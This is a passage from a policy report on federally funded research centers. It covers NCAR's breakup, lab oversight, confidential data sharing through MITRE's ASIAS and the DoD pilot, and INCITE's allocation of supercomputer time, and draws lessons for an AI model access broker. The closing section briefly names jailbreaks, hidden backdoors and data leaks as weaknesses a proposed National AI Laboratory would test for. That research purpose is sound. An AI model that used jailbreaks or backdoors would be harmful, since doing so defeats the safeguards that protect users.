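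The November memo shows that OMB was planning the breakup before Trump's outburst in December, so the outburst cannot be the whole explanation. Retaliation is still possible, because the campaign over Peters was also under way well before December. Judge Jackson wrote that the dispute with Colorado may have motivated the transfer, and that the government's other actions against the state strengthened the inference of retaliation. But he was ruling on a temporary order and made no final finding about motives. Most likely, officials had already decided to act against climate research, and the quarrel with Colorado affected when they announced it and how hard they pushed.

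#### Damage before a final decision

The injunction could not bring back the people who had left. *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer* (Zhang, 2026) reports that UCAR had lost eight employees from the laboratory that supports the supercomputer and another 16 from elsewhere in the organization. About 60 people run the facility full-time, and training for their jobs can take years. Three important user-support posts were vacant, so researchers who relied on the supercomputer were getting less help. In June, *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center* (Waldman, 2026) reported that equipment was up for sale and that several critical projects had stopped, perhaps for good.

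In late August NCAR was still operating, and UCAR still ran the supercomputer. The Environmental Defense Fund had just filed another lawsuit to save the center's climate research and its main building in Boulder. The courts had not yet decided whether NSF could go ahead with the breakup.

The center's long-term status did not prevent any of this. It may even have hurt the center, since NSF's leaders had privately worried that it was too large and complex to adapt when an administration's priorities changed. A new administration may see the permanence that the rules encourage as an obstacle.

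### Too much control and too little

Most of the control sponsors exercise is unrelated to a center's conclusions. At the Energy Department, which sponsors 16 laboratories, the usual complaint is about routine management. An office of federal employees on or near each site supervises the laboratory. In 2013 three think tanks that seldom agree, the Center for American Progress, the Heritage Foundation and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, jointly accused the department of micromanagement. According to Gallo, they argued that hundreds of officials were approving or double-checking decisions that scientists and laboratory managers should make, which added delay and cost to ordinary business.

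If they were right, the department had lost much of the model's original advantage, which was to free researchers from federal bureaucracy. Such critics want the government to set the overall direction, provide the money and leave the methods to the laboratory. They accept that the department should punish an operator that fails, and replace it if necessary, but they object to imposing new rules on every laboratory because of one laboratory's mistake.

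Some of those mistakes were expensive. In 2004 Los Alamos shut down for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after it mishandled classified data and a laser accident there partly blinded a student. Two of its computer hard drives had gone missing in 2000. In 1992 a Senate subcommittee complained that the government's financial controls over centers were inconsistent and had contributed to millions of dollars of waste. GAO has listed some or all of the Energy Department's contract management as a high risk for fraud and waste since the early 1990s.

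The two complaints can both be true, because an agency can check every purchase and still not know whether a laboratory is worth its budget. GAO found in 2019 that the department's annual evaluations of its contractors contained too little about costs to help officials decide whether to extend a contract. Since 2002 the department has been shifting from checking individual transactions to reviewing information that the laboratories collect about their own performance. This should reduce the micromanagement, but it makes the department more dependent on the laboratories' honesty. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government bodies on management, warned in 2013 that some laboratories' systems were better developed than others, and that the department needed to verify that these systems could catch problems early.

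This bears only indirectly on candor, because approving a purchase is not the same as editing a scientific paper. But an official who controls more routine decisions has more chances to slow down work they dislike, and a scientist would find it hard to tell such delays from ordinary ones.

### Renewal without competition

Sponsors rarely use the threat of replacement. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's contract, which dates from 1964, is not unusually old. Associated Universities has run the National Radio Astronomy Observatory since 1956, and RAND's work for the Air Force goes back to 1946. In 2008 GAO found that most agencies required open competition for the contracts to run their centers, but the Defense Department still awarded them without it. The department had responded to criticism by reviewing its centers more thoroughly before renewing their contracts. A year later, NASA's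 inspector general found that the agency had not assessed possible competitors for the contract to run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, although the regulation required it to. NASA therefore could not tell whether it was getting the best value.

Supporters of competition think it disciplines operators in ways supervision alone cannot. A commission on the Energy Department's laboratories took this view in 2003. Congress had already acted on it through spending laws that, from fiscal 1998 to 2009, required the department to open all its laboratory contracts to competition unless the secretary granted a waiver and justified it in detail.

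In 2009 the Energy Department concluded that most of the new contractors had performed no better overall than the old ones, and that the improvements it did find might have happened anyway. A competition took about 18 months and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. The department had an interest in finding little benefit, since competitions are a lot of work for its own staff too. But the finding is plausible, because few organizations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory. When the department replaced the operator of Los Alamos in 2018 over health and safety problems, the winning partnership included the University of California, which had been part of the previous team.

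A long tenure can strengthen or weaken an operator's independence from its sponsor. An operator that expects to compete for its contract has to impress the agency that will pick the winner, so it has reason to avoid publishing an embarrassing study in the year before the competition. An operator with a secure contract risks less by annoying its sponsor. But after decades of working beside the same officials, it may share their assumptions and no longer notice what an outsider would question. More competition would probably do more to control costs than to improve candor.

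### Candor and caution

The known cases suggest that secure funding has protected candor more often than it has encouraged caution, but they are a biased sample. People remember RAND's bomber study because RAND disagreed with the Air Force and was persuasive. Outsiders are unlikely to hear when an official declines to approve a study or an author softens a conclusion before the sponsor sees it. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing the studies that centers proposed with those that sponsors approved, and early drafts with final reports. The regulation does not require anyone to publish such records.

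The successful disagreements were also alike in that someone with power had a use for the unwelcome answer. The Air Force wanted its bombers to survive a war, so it could use a report that found its bases vulnerable. The Institute for Defense Analyses could tell Congress that the Air Force had overstated the savings on the F-22 because Congress needed a reliable figure. NCAR's climate scientists had no such ally among the officials planning the breakup, who did not want the work to continue at the center. These scientists had evidently not become timid after more than 60 years of federal funding, but the funding did not protect them.

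A second customer seems to protect a center more than a longer agreement does. JASON outlived the Pentagon's decision because another agency wanted its advice, and RAND was in a stronger position against the Air Force because the secretary of defense was also a client. Having other customers offers less protection when the pressure comes from above the agencies. The White House went ahead even though the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Air Force and the Navy all use the modeling done on NCAR's supercomputer.

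## Can a center be trusted with rival companies' confidential data?

A company that gives its files to a center has a more immediate reason to worry that they will reach its competitors, a regulator or the press than to worry about pressure from the center's sponsor. The closest existing precedent for an AI access broker is probably a program in which competing airlines voluntarily give MITRE records of what goes wrong on their flights.

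### Airline safety records at MITRE

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) in October 2007 to find hazards before they cause accidents. The FAA funds it and chose MITRE, which runs the agency's aviation research center, to develop and maintain the system.

The confidential data that airlines contribute is mainly digital flight data, which aircraft record automatically in normal operation, and voluntary reports, in which employees describe their own safety violations without fear of legal or disciplinary action. By January 2013 the program could draw on more than 136,000 of these reports and on recordings from more than 9 million flights, according to the Department of Transportation inspector general's audit *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). MITRE's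 analysts combine this material with radar tracks, weather data and air traffic procedures to see, for instance, whether crews at several airlines have trouble with the same approach to a runway. No airline would want its passengers or rivals to read such records, and pilots might stop writing candid reports if their names could get out.

Accounts differ on how many airlines first agreed to share data with ASIAS. MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years Advancing Aviation Safety* gives four, the program's own history gives seven, and the inspector general counted 11. By September 2020 the program had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA estimated accounted for 99% of air carrier operations, according to a second audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021). ASIAS now lists 45 commercial airlines and many smaller operators as members.

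NBAA (2017), the trade association for business aviation, called MITRE a trusted third party whose role gives peace of mind to operators with privacy concerns. NBAA's members take part in the data-sharing program, so it is not a neutral source. But the program is voluntary, and airlines that lost trust in MITRE could have stopped sending data.

#### Removing names and controlling studies

According to the 2013 audit, airlines remove information that identifies the crew and the company before they submit anything. MITRE presumably still has some way of telling whose data is whose, because each airline can log in to a MITRE portal and compare its own data with averages for similar airlines. Removing the identifying information therefore can't be the only protection. In 2015 the participants also agreed to let analysts match different records of the same flight. This gives a fuller picture of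 what happened, but it weakens anonymity, because someone who can link a recording to a radar track can probably work out whose aircraft it was.

The airlines therefore also rely on rules about who may use the data. Each airline signs a memorandum with MITRE that covers how MITRE may collect, store, use and share the airline's data. According to ASIAS's *About* page, the program focuses on systemic safety issues and is not meant to punish anyone.

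MITRE holds the data but does not decide what to do with it. For most of the program's life, an executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labor organizations made those decisions. The board assigned teams to studies, approved every analysis, and sent the findings to joint government and industry safety teams, which decided whether anyone should act on them. A Federal Register (2014) notice describes a procedure in which one analysis team sent de-identified results to the board, which decided how to distribute them. In 2024 the program joined a new body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which had evolved from the board. It has one chair from industry and one from the government.

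This arrangement reassures the airlines, but it also gives the companies under study a say in which studies are done. The 2021 audit found that the FAA lacked a robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. Without one, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the board rejected a study because it was unimportant or because it was embarrassing.

#### What the regulator may not see

The FAA both funds the program and inspects the airlines, which would be unlikely to report their mistakes if an inspector could use them as evidence. The program therefore keeps the confidential data from most of the FAA. In 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts had access, mainly for program managers, board members and people on the commercial safety team. Most inspectors never saw any of the data. An inspector could join a board-approved study involving the airline they oversaw, under strict nondisclosure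 rules, and some airlines chose to show inspectors the airline's own records.

Many inspectors wanted to see national trends, which were less sensitive. If several airlines were having the same problem with one type of aircraft, an inspector at another airline could look for it there. Of the 292 inspectors and analysts in the inspector general's survey who had heard of the program, 216 thought access to such trends would improve their oversight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, made a similar point after a Colgan Air flight crashed in New York State in 2009. Colgan did not have a fully working flight-data program, and the board thought the airline might have benefited from other airlines' information about the same aircraft.

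The FAA promised to give inspectors these trends by the end of 2010, then postponed this to December 2015. The 2021 audit found that inspectors still did not have them. HSToday reported that the FAA planned to carry out all of the audit's recommendations by June 2022. The delay was partly due to confidentiality and partly because the FAA wanted to wait for a new inspection system, which was also late. When an FAA office complained that it couldn't identify emerging national trends without the data, the program's officials replied that they could not give it direct access because the data was confidential. One drawback of keeping the airlines' trust this way is that safety inspectors know less than they could.

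The public sees even less. On October 28, 2026, the FAA finalized an order that generally exempts information the industry volunteers through the safety team from Freedom of Information Act requests. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the order covers safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records, and that the protection can last indefinitely. The order does not cover possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse, and the FAA may still release data that doesn't identify anyone.

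The order also protects information about whether companies have adopted the team's recommended improvements. The FAA argued in its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) that companies would be reluctant to share sensitive information if the public could obtain it, and that others might use it for purposes unrelated to safety. This is plausible for a pilot's admission of a mistake or an unconfirmed hazard, but less persuasive for an airline's decision to ignore a recommendation, which a passenger might reasonably want to know about.

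#### What the program has found

The program's first study examined cockpit warnings that an aircraft is too close to the ground. Pilots in Northern California were reporting more false or unnecessary alerts, which are dangerous because crews may learn to ignore them. Analysts used the findings to identify other places with many alerts, and the commercial safety team adopted three measures in response. In 2014 the team adopted its first measures based entirely on the program's data, without an accident or incident to prompt them. The program also helped the FAA and industry assess the risk of collisions between aircraft landing on neighboring runways at Denver, which led in 2022 to a new approach path slightly offset from the old one.

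No single airline could easily have made all these discoveries from its own records, but there are fairly few of them. By late 2013 the commercial safety team had identified 76 safety measures since 2007, and only five of the measures it had put in place came from the program's confidential data. The team had reported an 83% fall in the rate of fatal accidents, but that report came in 2007, the year the program began, so the fall can't be attributed to the program.

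The program's reliance on voluntary participation also limits the quality of its data. In 2013 it had digital flight data for only about 41% of US airline operations, and for some types of aircraft it had none. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its own recordings each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download them. MITRE could detect such gaps but could only ask the airline to fix them. Plans to predict accidents have also been delayed. In 2013 the FAA had a plan to improve the system's predictive abilities through 2018, but by 2021 it did not expect to integrate them fully until 2025. According to ASIAS, work on a modernized system began in 2025.

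### Defense contractors' data without each contractor's consent

Airlines can refuse to take part in ASIAS. The Defense Department, by contrast, has tested giving centers its contractors' confidential data without asking the contractors.

The purchasing regulation gives centers special access to supplier data, but the Trade Secrets Act prohibits government employees from disclosing a company's secrets without permission. Center researchers therefore generally had to sign a nondisclosure agreement with each company whose data they wanted to use. This was manageable for a study of one missile but not for a study of the whole industry, because the department's large databases contain information from hundreds of contractors.

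For a 2017 report on the cost of military software, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute sent roughly 100 requests to companies with data in one of the Defense Department's systems. None replied, and the researchers had to do without up-to-date data. They told GAO that the companies had nothing to gain by answering. GAO describes the episode in *Improved Oversight and Evaluation Needed for DOD's Data Access Pilot Program* (2020).

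At the Defense Department's request, Congress authorized a three-year pilot program in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017. The program let defense officials share contractors' sensitive data with centers, but only for technical, professional or administrative work for the department. Researchers signed one agreement written for the pilot instead of a separate one with each company. The program began on December 21, 2017.

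#### How much the centers used it

Six of the department's ten centers joined. By September 2019 they had enrolled 33 projects, about 1.5% of their total. Researchers on 11 of these later found that they did not need the data, and another 11 projects were complete. The four centers that did not join already had other ways to get what they needed. The Aerospace Corporation, for example, still relied on contract clauses that require manufacturers to share information with it directly.

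Two of the completed projects used data on parts, production and costs from many suppliers to study whether American industry could make enough munitions. Another looked for early signs that an Air Force contractor would perform badly, and the Air Force paid for a follow-up. A study of software purchases was useful partly because it exposed large gaps in the department's records.

GAO did not measure how much time the program saved. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses said that getting an agreement from every company would have been essentially impossible, so the main benefit was making some studies possible. The researchers wanted the program to continue, but the 100 unanswered requests support their account. The program also caused delays, because sponsors and centers took from a few weeks to seven months to settle questions about the requirements and update their agreements.

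Even with legal permission, researchers could not always get the data. Some Air Force researchers at RAND could not enter certain databases because they lacked a military or government email address. In another system, they had to ask each document's owner separately for access.

#### Safeguards that nobody checked

The written safeguards were strict. Researchers had to disclose their finances and stay off projects in which they had a financial interest. They could use confidential data only for the task that justified their access, and the center could not use it for other research or to compete with anyone. A researcher evaluating a company's bid had to report any approach from that company about a job and withdraw from the evaluation. Parent organizations had to certify each year that they had reviewed the financial disclosures, and centers had to report any unlawful leak.

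GAO found that none of the six centers' agreements included the rule about job offers. The agreements also left out one of the three officials to be notified of a leak. Only two parent organizations could show GAO the annual certification, and both produced it after the audit had started, one of them after reading a draft of the report. The defense office in charge of the program didn't know about any of these gaps until GAO pointed them out.

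This happened because nobody had the job of checking that the safeguards were in place, so different people checked different things on different projects. For some projects, a sponsor's official collected the researchers' forms. For others, database managers collected them before granting access. The department had also just split the office that designed the program, which distracted the people responsible for it.

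GAO's report describes no leak or misuse of a company's data, which is mildly reassuring, but the department checked so little that it might have missed one. Most of the missing safeguards concerned the researchers' own interests, which are hard for a supplier to observe. For example, a manufacturer would have no way of knowing that an analyst reading its prices had just received a job offer from a competitor.

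The department also could not easily judge whether the program worked. It had no plan to evaluate the program, partly because officials assumed that GAO would do so, and it lacked the initial paperwork for 11 of the 33 projects. GAO made six recommendations, including that the department verify the safeguards and plan a proper evaluation, and the department agreed to all of them. The authority was due to end on December 21, 2020 unless Congress extended it or made it permanent.

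The pilot shows how a sponsor can overcome companies' indifference, but it depended on data the government already had. A similar law would not help a broker obtain information that a company had never given the government.

### Software flaws and the Tor subpoena

The Software Engineering Institute also handles another kind of company secret, security flaws that have not yet been fixed. Since 1988 its CERT Coordination Center has helped software makers fix these flaws before criminals can exploit them. Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the institute instead of contacting every affected company, which is especially useful when the same faulty code appears in many products. The staff identify the affected companies, send them the details in confidence, and help them coordinate repairs. They then publish a description so users know to update. This work is separate from MITRE's CVE list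 of publicly known flaws.

Under its published policy, the institute normally discloses a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the companies have fixed it. It can move the date in unusual cases, such as when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Companies get time to fix the flaw and a chance to comment, but they cannot keep it secret indefinitely by failing to respond. ASIAS has no such deadline, and its governing body decides when to release a finding.

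The institute also does research for its government sponsor, and in 2014 this brought it into conflict with the makers of Tor. Tor is free software that hides its users' internet addresses by sending their traffic through computers run by volunteers. Its users include dissidents, journalists and criminals. Two researchers from the institute were due to give a talk that summer on identifying Tor users, but the conference withdrew it because the institute had not approved the material for release. At the end of July the Tor Project, the nonprofit behind the software, announced that it had found and removed a group of computers that someone had been using for about five months to try to identify users. It believed that the researchers were responsible, and complained that it had spent months trying to get information from them.

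The court record comes from the prosecution of Brian Farrell, whom the government accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, an illegal online market that operated through Tor. In an order of February 23, 2016, Judge Richard Jones of the federal district court in Seattle wrote that the institute had identified Farrell's internet address while doing research on Tor that the Defense Department funded. Law enforcement then obtained the information by subpoenaing the university. Jones denied Farrell's request for more material about the method and the institute's dealings with the government. He reasoned that Tor users have to reveal their addresses to strangers' computers to connect, so Farrell had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his address.

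In November 2015 the Tor Project alleged that the FBI had paid Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million to attack Tor's users. It cited people in the security community but produced no documents. The FBI called the allegation inaccurate. Without mentioning Tor, the university stated that it complies with lawful subpoenas and receives no funding for doing so. The order confirms that the Defense Department paid for the research and that investigators obtained the result by subpoena. It does not settle whether investigators knew about the work beforehand or influenced it, or what ethical review the university carried out. Farrell pleaded guilty, so no trial examined these questions.

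A software maker might reasonably expect an organization known for warning companies about flaws to warn it as well, but the Tor Project had trouble getting details from researchers whose work the Defense Department was paying for. The institute did not betray a company that had trusted it with data, since Tor's users had given it nothing and the Tor Project was not its client. Still, a center that repairs flaws for companies and studies them for the government can have a conflict between those jobs even if it never sells anything.

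Like any body that keeps sensitive records, a center can promise not to share data voluntarily, but it cannot promise to withhold data if a court orders its release. The FAA's new order may block a journalist's request under the Freedom of Information Act, but an exemption from that act does not by itself defeat a subpoena. A center has more control over what data it collects and how long to keep the data. If an airline removes a pilot's name before sending a report to MITRE, MITRE has no name to disclose, so the airline is better protected than if it relied on MITRE to remove the name later.

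### Who gets to study the data

Outside researchers have little part in any of these arrangements. MITRE's analysts and teams approved by the board study the airlines' data, and the members receive the results. ASIAS lists 15 universities as members, but the list does not specify what they may access. In the FAA's proposal for the new order, third parties could receive protected information only if they were already taking part in the safety team's work and gave written assurances.

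The Defense Department's pilot was even narrower. A university economist who wanted the same cost data would have had to write to the companies, as the institute's researchers did with their 100 letters. Even the centers' own staff could not reuse the data for a different study. Outsiders play a larger role at the Software Engineering Institute because they find and report many of the flaws, but they mostly receive a published summary in return and cannot read what the companies told the institute in confidence.

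Secrets are much easier to protect when outsiders have no access to them. A center employs its analysts, so it can train them, inspect their finances and dismiss them if they break the rules. It also controls which questions they work on and what they publish. A broker would have to admit researchers who work for someone else, bring their own questions and build their careers on publishing the answers. If it gave developers the kind of control over each study that ASIAS participants have, they could block the research most likely to embarrass them.

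## Do centers give outside researchers fair access to scarce facilities?

Some centers already admit outside researchers who want to publish their findings. These researchers apply to use the Energy Department's supercomputers and X-ray sources, and NSF-funded telescopes. The purchasing regulation does not require the centers to choose among applicants fairly, so applicants rely on other laws and the agencies' and laboratories' own policies for fair treatment.

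The DOE Office of Science, the Energy Department's basic research arm, calls such a place a user facility. By its definition, a user facility must be open to anyone regardless of nationality or employer, allocate its resources by merit review, and support an organization that represents its users. A user facility also may not compete with an available private service, and a similar rule bars centers from competing with industry.

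### How INCITE awards computer time

The department's INCITE program (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) gives researchers time on two of the world's most powerful supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. Both laboratories are centers, and their computing facilities jointly manage the program. A 2004 law requires competitive, merit-reviewed access to such machines.

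INCITE allocates up to 60% of the available time on each machine, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026). The Energy Department awards up to 30% through a separate competition for projects close to its own mission, and the directors of the two facilities award the remaining 10%. Because the department has its own share, it has less reason to favor its own priorities in INCITE's scientific competition.

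INCITE invites proposals once a year. For 2027, it accepted new proposals from April 8 to June 15, 2026, with decisions due in November. Researchers from universities, government laboratories and companies may apply, regardless of their country or funding source. They must show that their work needs a machine of this size and could not be done elsewhere. An average award is worth several million dollars, according to *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026).

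Under INCITE's policies (2024), each proposal then goes through two reviews. In the technical review, computing specialists, mostly from the two facilities, check whether the applicants' software would use the machine efficiently. The best evidence is a test run on the machine, so applicants often ask a facility director for a small starter allocation beforehand. A proposal can be rejected for a poor technical score, but a good score isn't enough to win an award.

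Scientific merit counts for more. Panels of outside experts, one for each discipline, judge the research's importance, its method, the team and the amount of time requested. Three panel members read each proposal closely before the panel meets to rate and rank all the proposals. Reviewers must sign conflict-of-interest forms and may not rate or discuss a proposal in which they have a conflict. Reviewers' names are secret, but the panels see applicants' names because they score the team's competence.

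A committee of the facilities' directors, science directors and other managers makes the awards. It mostly follows the panels' rankings but can weigh other considerations, and it may cut a project's hours to make room for others. The Energy Department must approve every project. Applicants receive the written reviews but not their ratings or rankings.

An applicant rejected by INCITE can appeal to the program manager or the facility directors, who sit on the committee that made the decision. They will consider procedural or clerical errors but will not reconsider the proposal's scientific merit. A successful appeal may not bring computer time quickly, because INCITE awards all its hours at once and keeps none in reserve.

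### Who wins

In November 2025, INCITE (2025) announced awards to 75 projects for 2026. The table uses Berrill and colleagues' later summary, whose counts of proposals and early-career awards each differ by one from the announcement's. The other rows also include the early-career applicants.

| Applicants | Proposals | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 75 | 53% |
| New proposals | 122 | 56 | 46% |
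| Renewals of multiyear projects | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Early-career researchers | 37 | 13 | 35% |

Applicants asked for about 2.2 times the computing time available on Frontier and 1.8 times the time available on Aurora. Reviewers considered 88% of the proposals, or about 125, meritorious, but roughly 50 of those teams received no time. Most of the difficult choices were therefore between good proposals, where reviewers can reasonably disagree and the appeals process does not help.

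A success rate of 46% for new proposals is high for INCITE, whose policies put the historical rate at between a quarter and a third. But competition has been growing. The program received 108 proposals for 2024, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*, and made 75 awards, the same number as for 2026.

The success of renewals is weak evidence of favoritism toward incumbents, because these projects had already won an open competition for a multiyear award and the program manager has to clear them before they can apply to continue. A better test would compare new proposals from past winners with those from newcomers, but the program's summary does not report the two groups separately.

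The figures for INCITE's early-career track are more direct evidence. The track is for researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have never led an INCITE project. Reviewers rated 89% of their proposals meritorious, about the same as for all proposals, but only 35% won time. If all 37 early-career proposals were new, about half of the other new proposals won. In a single year, a gap of this size could be chance, and "meritorious" is broad enough to hide real differences in quality. The gap could also reflect an advantage for experienced teams, who are more likely to have good test data and to be known to the panel. INCITE partly compensates by reserving 10% of its time for early-career researchers, who received 16% for 2026.

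The laboratories' own staff can compete too. Of the ten winners that INCITE's announcement highlighted, three work at other Energy Department laboratories and two at companies. INCITE's policies require reviewers with conflicts to withdraw but state no similar rule for the awards committee, so an applicant from Argonne or Oak Ridge could have senior colleagues on it. Nothing in the published figures shows that this has affected an award, but an outsider would need success rates by employer to check, and the figures do not include them.

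### Telescope time

The National Radio Astronomy Observatory, an NSF center, allocates time on its telescopes in much the same way. It invites proposals twice a year from astronomers anywhere in the world, panels of scientists rank them, and a committee fits the best ones into the schedule. Observers do not pay. Rank matters a little less than at INCITE because a telescope can see a given part of the sky only at certain hours, so a middling proposal may get time if no better one needs that slot.

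The observatory's rule on sharing data is stricter than anything in INCITE's published policies. A team normally has its observations to itself for a year, after which the observatory opens them to everyone, even if the team has lost interest or dislikes what it found.

Some of the best evidence on bias in awarding telescope time comes from the Hubble Space Telescope, whose science institute is not an FFRDC. For years, proposals led by men succeeded slightly more often than those led by women. In 2018 the institute began hiding applicants' names from reviewers, and in the first round women did slightly better than men. The differences were small and one round is weak evidence, but the change was easy to make. Hubble's panels rank the science first and consider the team's qualifications only afterward. INCITE's panels consider both together, so a famous name has more chance to influence the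 score.

### Free if published, full price if private

The Energy Department offers outside users two standard contracts. Under the non-proprietary agreement, researchers use the facility without charge, cover their own costs, and let the results become public. Under the proprietary agreement, they pay the full cost of using the facility and can keep most of their data private, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*. Because taxpayers funded the machines, the public receives either the results or payment for their use. INCITE puts proprietary projects through the same peer review as other projects, so companies can't buy priority.

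Brookhaven National Laboratory's free *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2010), which follows the department's model, requires a final report without trade secrets but does not require a journal article. It also gives the government unlimited rights to the data, including the right to release it. These terms are probably better than a duty to publish, because a report can record null results, which journals often reject. Researchers keep the rights to their inventions, though the government may use them without paying. The laboratory reviews papers that its own scientists worked on, but the agreement gives it no veto over papers by independent users.

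Even paying customers of the department's supercomputing center at Berkeley must make their project's title and scope public and agree on "a meaningful list" of results for release, under NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016).

Users cannot negotiate these terms because the department does not permit changes to its template (SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, *User Agreement General Comments FAQ*, 2023). A small college therefore gets the same contract as a drug company, and a laboratory cannot add a gag clause for a researcher it distrusts. But the template favors the laboratory. At Brookhaven, the facility director's decision to approve or reject a project is final, and either side can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. A user with a complaint can go to an ombudsman, then to mediation, and eventually to court.

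### Foreign researchers

INCITE accepts applicants of any citizenship, but winning an award does not guarantee a foreign researcher access. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order approved in March 2026, requires a risk review before most foreign nationals can use the department's sites, information or technology. A US citizen must make each access decision. Approval lasts up to four years, or up to two for people from countries on the department's sensitive list.

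Under the order, a citizen of a "country of risk" normally needs an under secretary's approval to access certain restricted technologies. Researchers with a user agreement at an Office of Science facility, such as those at Argonne and Oak Ridge, are exempt from that step, but the order's other requirements still apply. Berkeley Lab (2026) also lets some users from other sensitive countries start work before their reviews are complete.

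Many members of Congress want tighter rules on foreign access to the national laboratories. Since April 2025 a law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the national security laboratories, but MeriTalk reported that it does not cover the other laboratories. In a June 2026 letter to the energy secretary, Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton complained that Chinese nationals had used the laboratories' user facilities more than 5,000 times in fiscal 2025, in person or remotely (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). A House bill, the *GATE Act of 2025*, would bar certain foreign nationals, including Chinese and Russian citizens, from the national laboratories (Office of Representative Pat Harrigan, 2026).

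The senators' figure is a count of visits and remote sessions, not people, and they do not identify any theft at a user facility in their letter. But the government has a legitimate reason to worry about espionage, and a panel of chemists is not equipped to assess that risk. When the Senate considered an earlier restriction, the department replied that the restriction would significantly affect the laboratories, according to AIP's FYI, a science policy news service. About 40,000 foreigners used the laboratories in fiscal 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia.

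These decisions are about trust and national policy, and the scientific panels have no say in them. They are at least separate from the panels' decisions, so a rejected applicant can in principle learn whether the reason was the proposal or the applicant's nationality.

### What would carry over to AI models

A broker that shared out only publicly owned computing, which is part of what the National AI Research Resource does, could copy INCITE almost unchanged. A broker for companies' models could still borrow much of it. Outside panels could judge the science while the broker's staff judged whether a project was feasible and safe. The broker could reserve a share of access for newcomers and give them small trial allocations, so they could produce pilot results without needing a developer's favor. With a standard contract, researchers would not each have to negotiate with the company's lawyers.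 The broker should probably also hide applicants' names while panels rank the science, as Hubble does, and check identities and funding afterward.

A broker of access to AI models would need a better appeals process than INCITE's. A scientist whom INCITE turns down can apply again next year or try the Department of Energy's other competition, but a researcher who wants to examine a particular model's internals may have nowhere else to go. A refusal could also reflect the developer's wishes, so someone who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

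INCITE's calendar would also be too slow. A team that applied in June 2026 would get its hours in February 2027, and by then a developer might have replaced the model the team wanted to study. The facility directors' 10%, for which researchers can apply at any time, is a better guide for urgent work. But it gives the directors a lot of discretion, so a broker would need to publish what it awarded this way and why.

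The main difference is ownership. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Frontier, but the government owns it, so the company cannot take it back if it dislikes a user's paper. An AI developer keeps control of its model and could withdraw it halfway through a project, or update it so that nobody could repeat the experiment. Researchers can also lose access to public machines. INCITE dropped Polaris, an older Argonne computer, from its 2027 competition, and NSF tried to take the Wyoming supercomputer away from its operator, UCAR. But INCITE's applicants knew before they applied that Polaris would not be available, and UCAR could challenge NSF in court under a law that does not apply to private companies.

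Researchers use the Frontier supercomputer to study proteins, stars and jet engines, and their findings are unlikely to embarrass its owner. A broker's users, by contrast, would be studying the AI developer's own product, and some would be looking for its faults. Merit review alone could not stop the developer from refusing even their best proposals.

For the same reason, the publish-or-pay bargain works badly with a private owner. The government gives away computer time because it wants the results made public. A developer might prefer the opposite, giving free access to researchers who report problems privately and charging those who insist on publishing. Private testing for a fee would also let a company commission several studies and release only the favorable ones. A broker with its own money could pay the developer for the computing and require researchers to publish. If it allowed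 private work, it could publish the title and scope of every project, as Berkeley does.

Access to AI models is also scarce in a different way from supercomputer time. An hour on one of Frontier's processors can be used only once, whereas a developer can run many copies of a model at the same time. Ordinary queries are limited mainly by cost, but deeper access is limited more by the risk of misuse and leaks, which grows with each person admitted. A panel that ranked proposals by scientific merit alone could rank a dangerous one first.

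INCITE avoids much of this problem by barring users from bringing classified information, or information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, onto its machines. An AI broker could not exclude the subject so easily, because safety researchers need to test whether a model can help someone build such a weapon.

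## What has been proposed or built for AI?

Most proposals to use FFRDCs for AI would have a center's own staff examine the models. The main federal program for outside researchers is the National AI Research Resource, which provides computers, data and software and whose operations are now run by two universities. Neither would give independent researchers access to models that developers prefer to keep closed.

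### A National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new center called the National AI Laboratory. Its staff would develop ways to measure what AI models can do and how reliably, and help turn these methods into international standards. They would look for security weaknesses in American and foreign models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hidden backdoors and leaks of sensitive data. They would also advise Commerce on which models and chips might need export controls.

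Much of the case for using an FFRDC is that it could pay more than a government office. The federation reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal pay cap, and that senior researchers there earn at least five times the cap. Some leading researchers also own shares in AI companies, which would complicate a government job. A center would have much the same problem, since it must be free of conflicts of interest.

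The federation proposes a smaller and a larger version of the laboratory. The smaller one, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for the Commerce Department. It could show that the idea works but could not do everything on the list. The federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and costs $130 million a year. Neither version would need to build industry-scale models, because the staff could experiment on models that companies had already trained.

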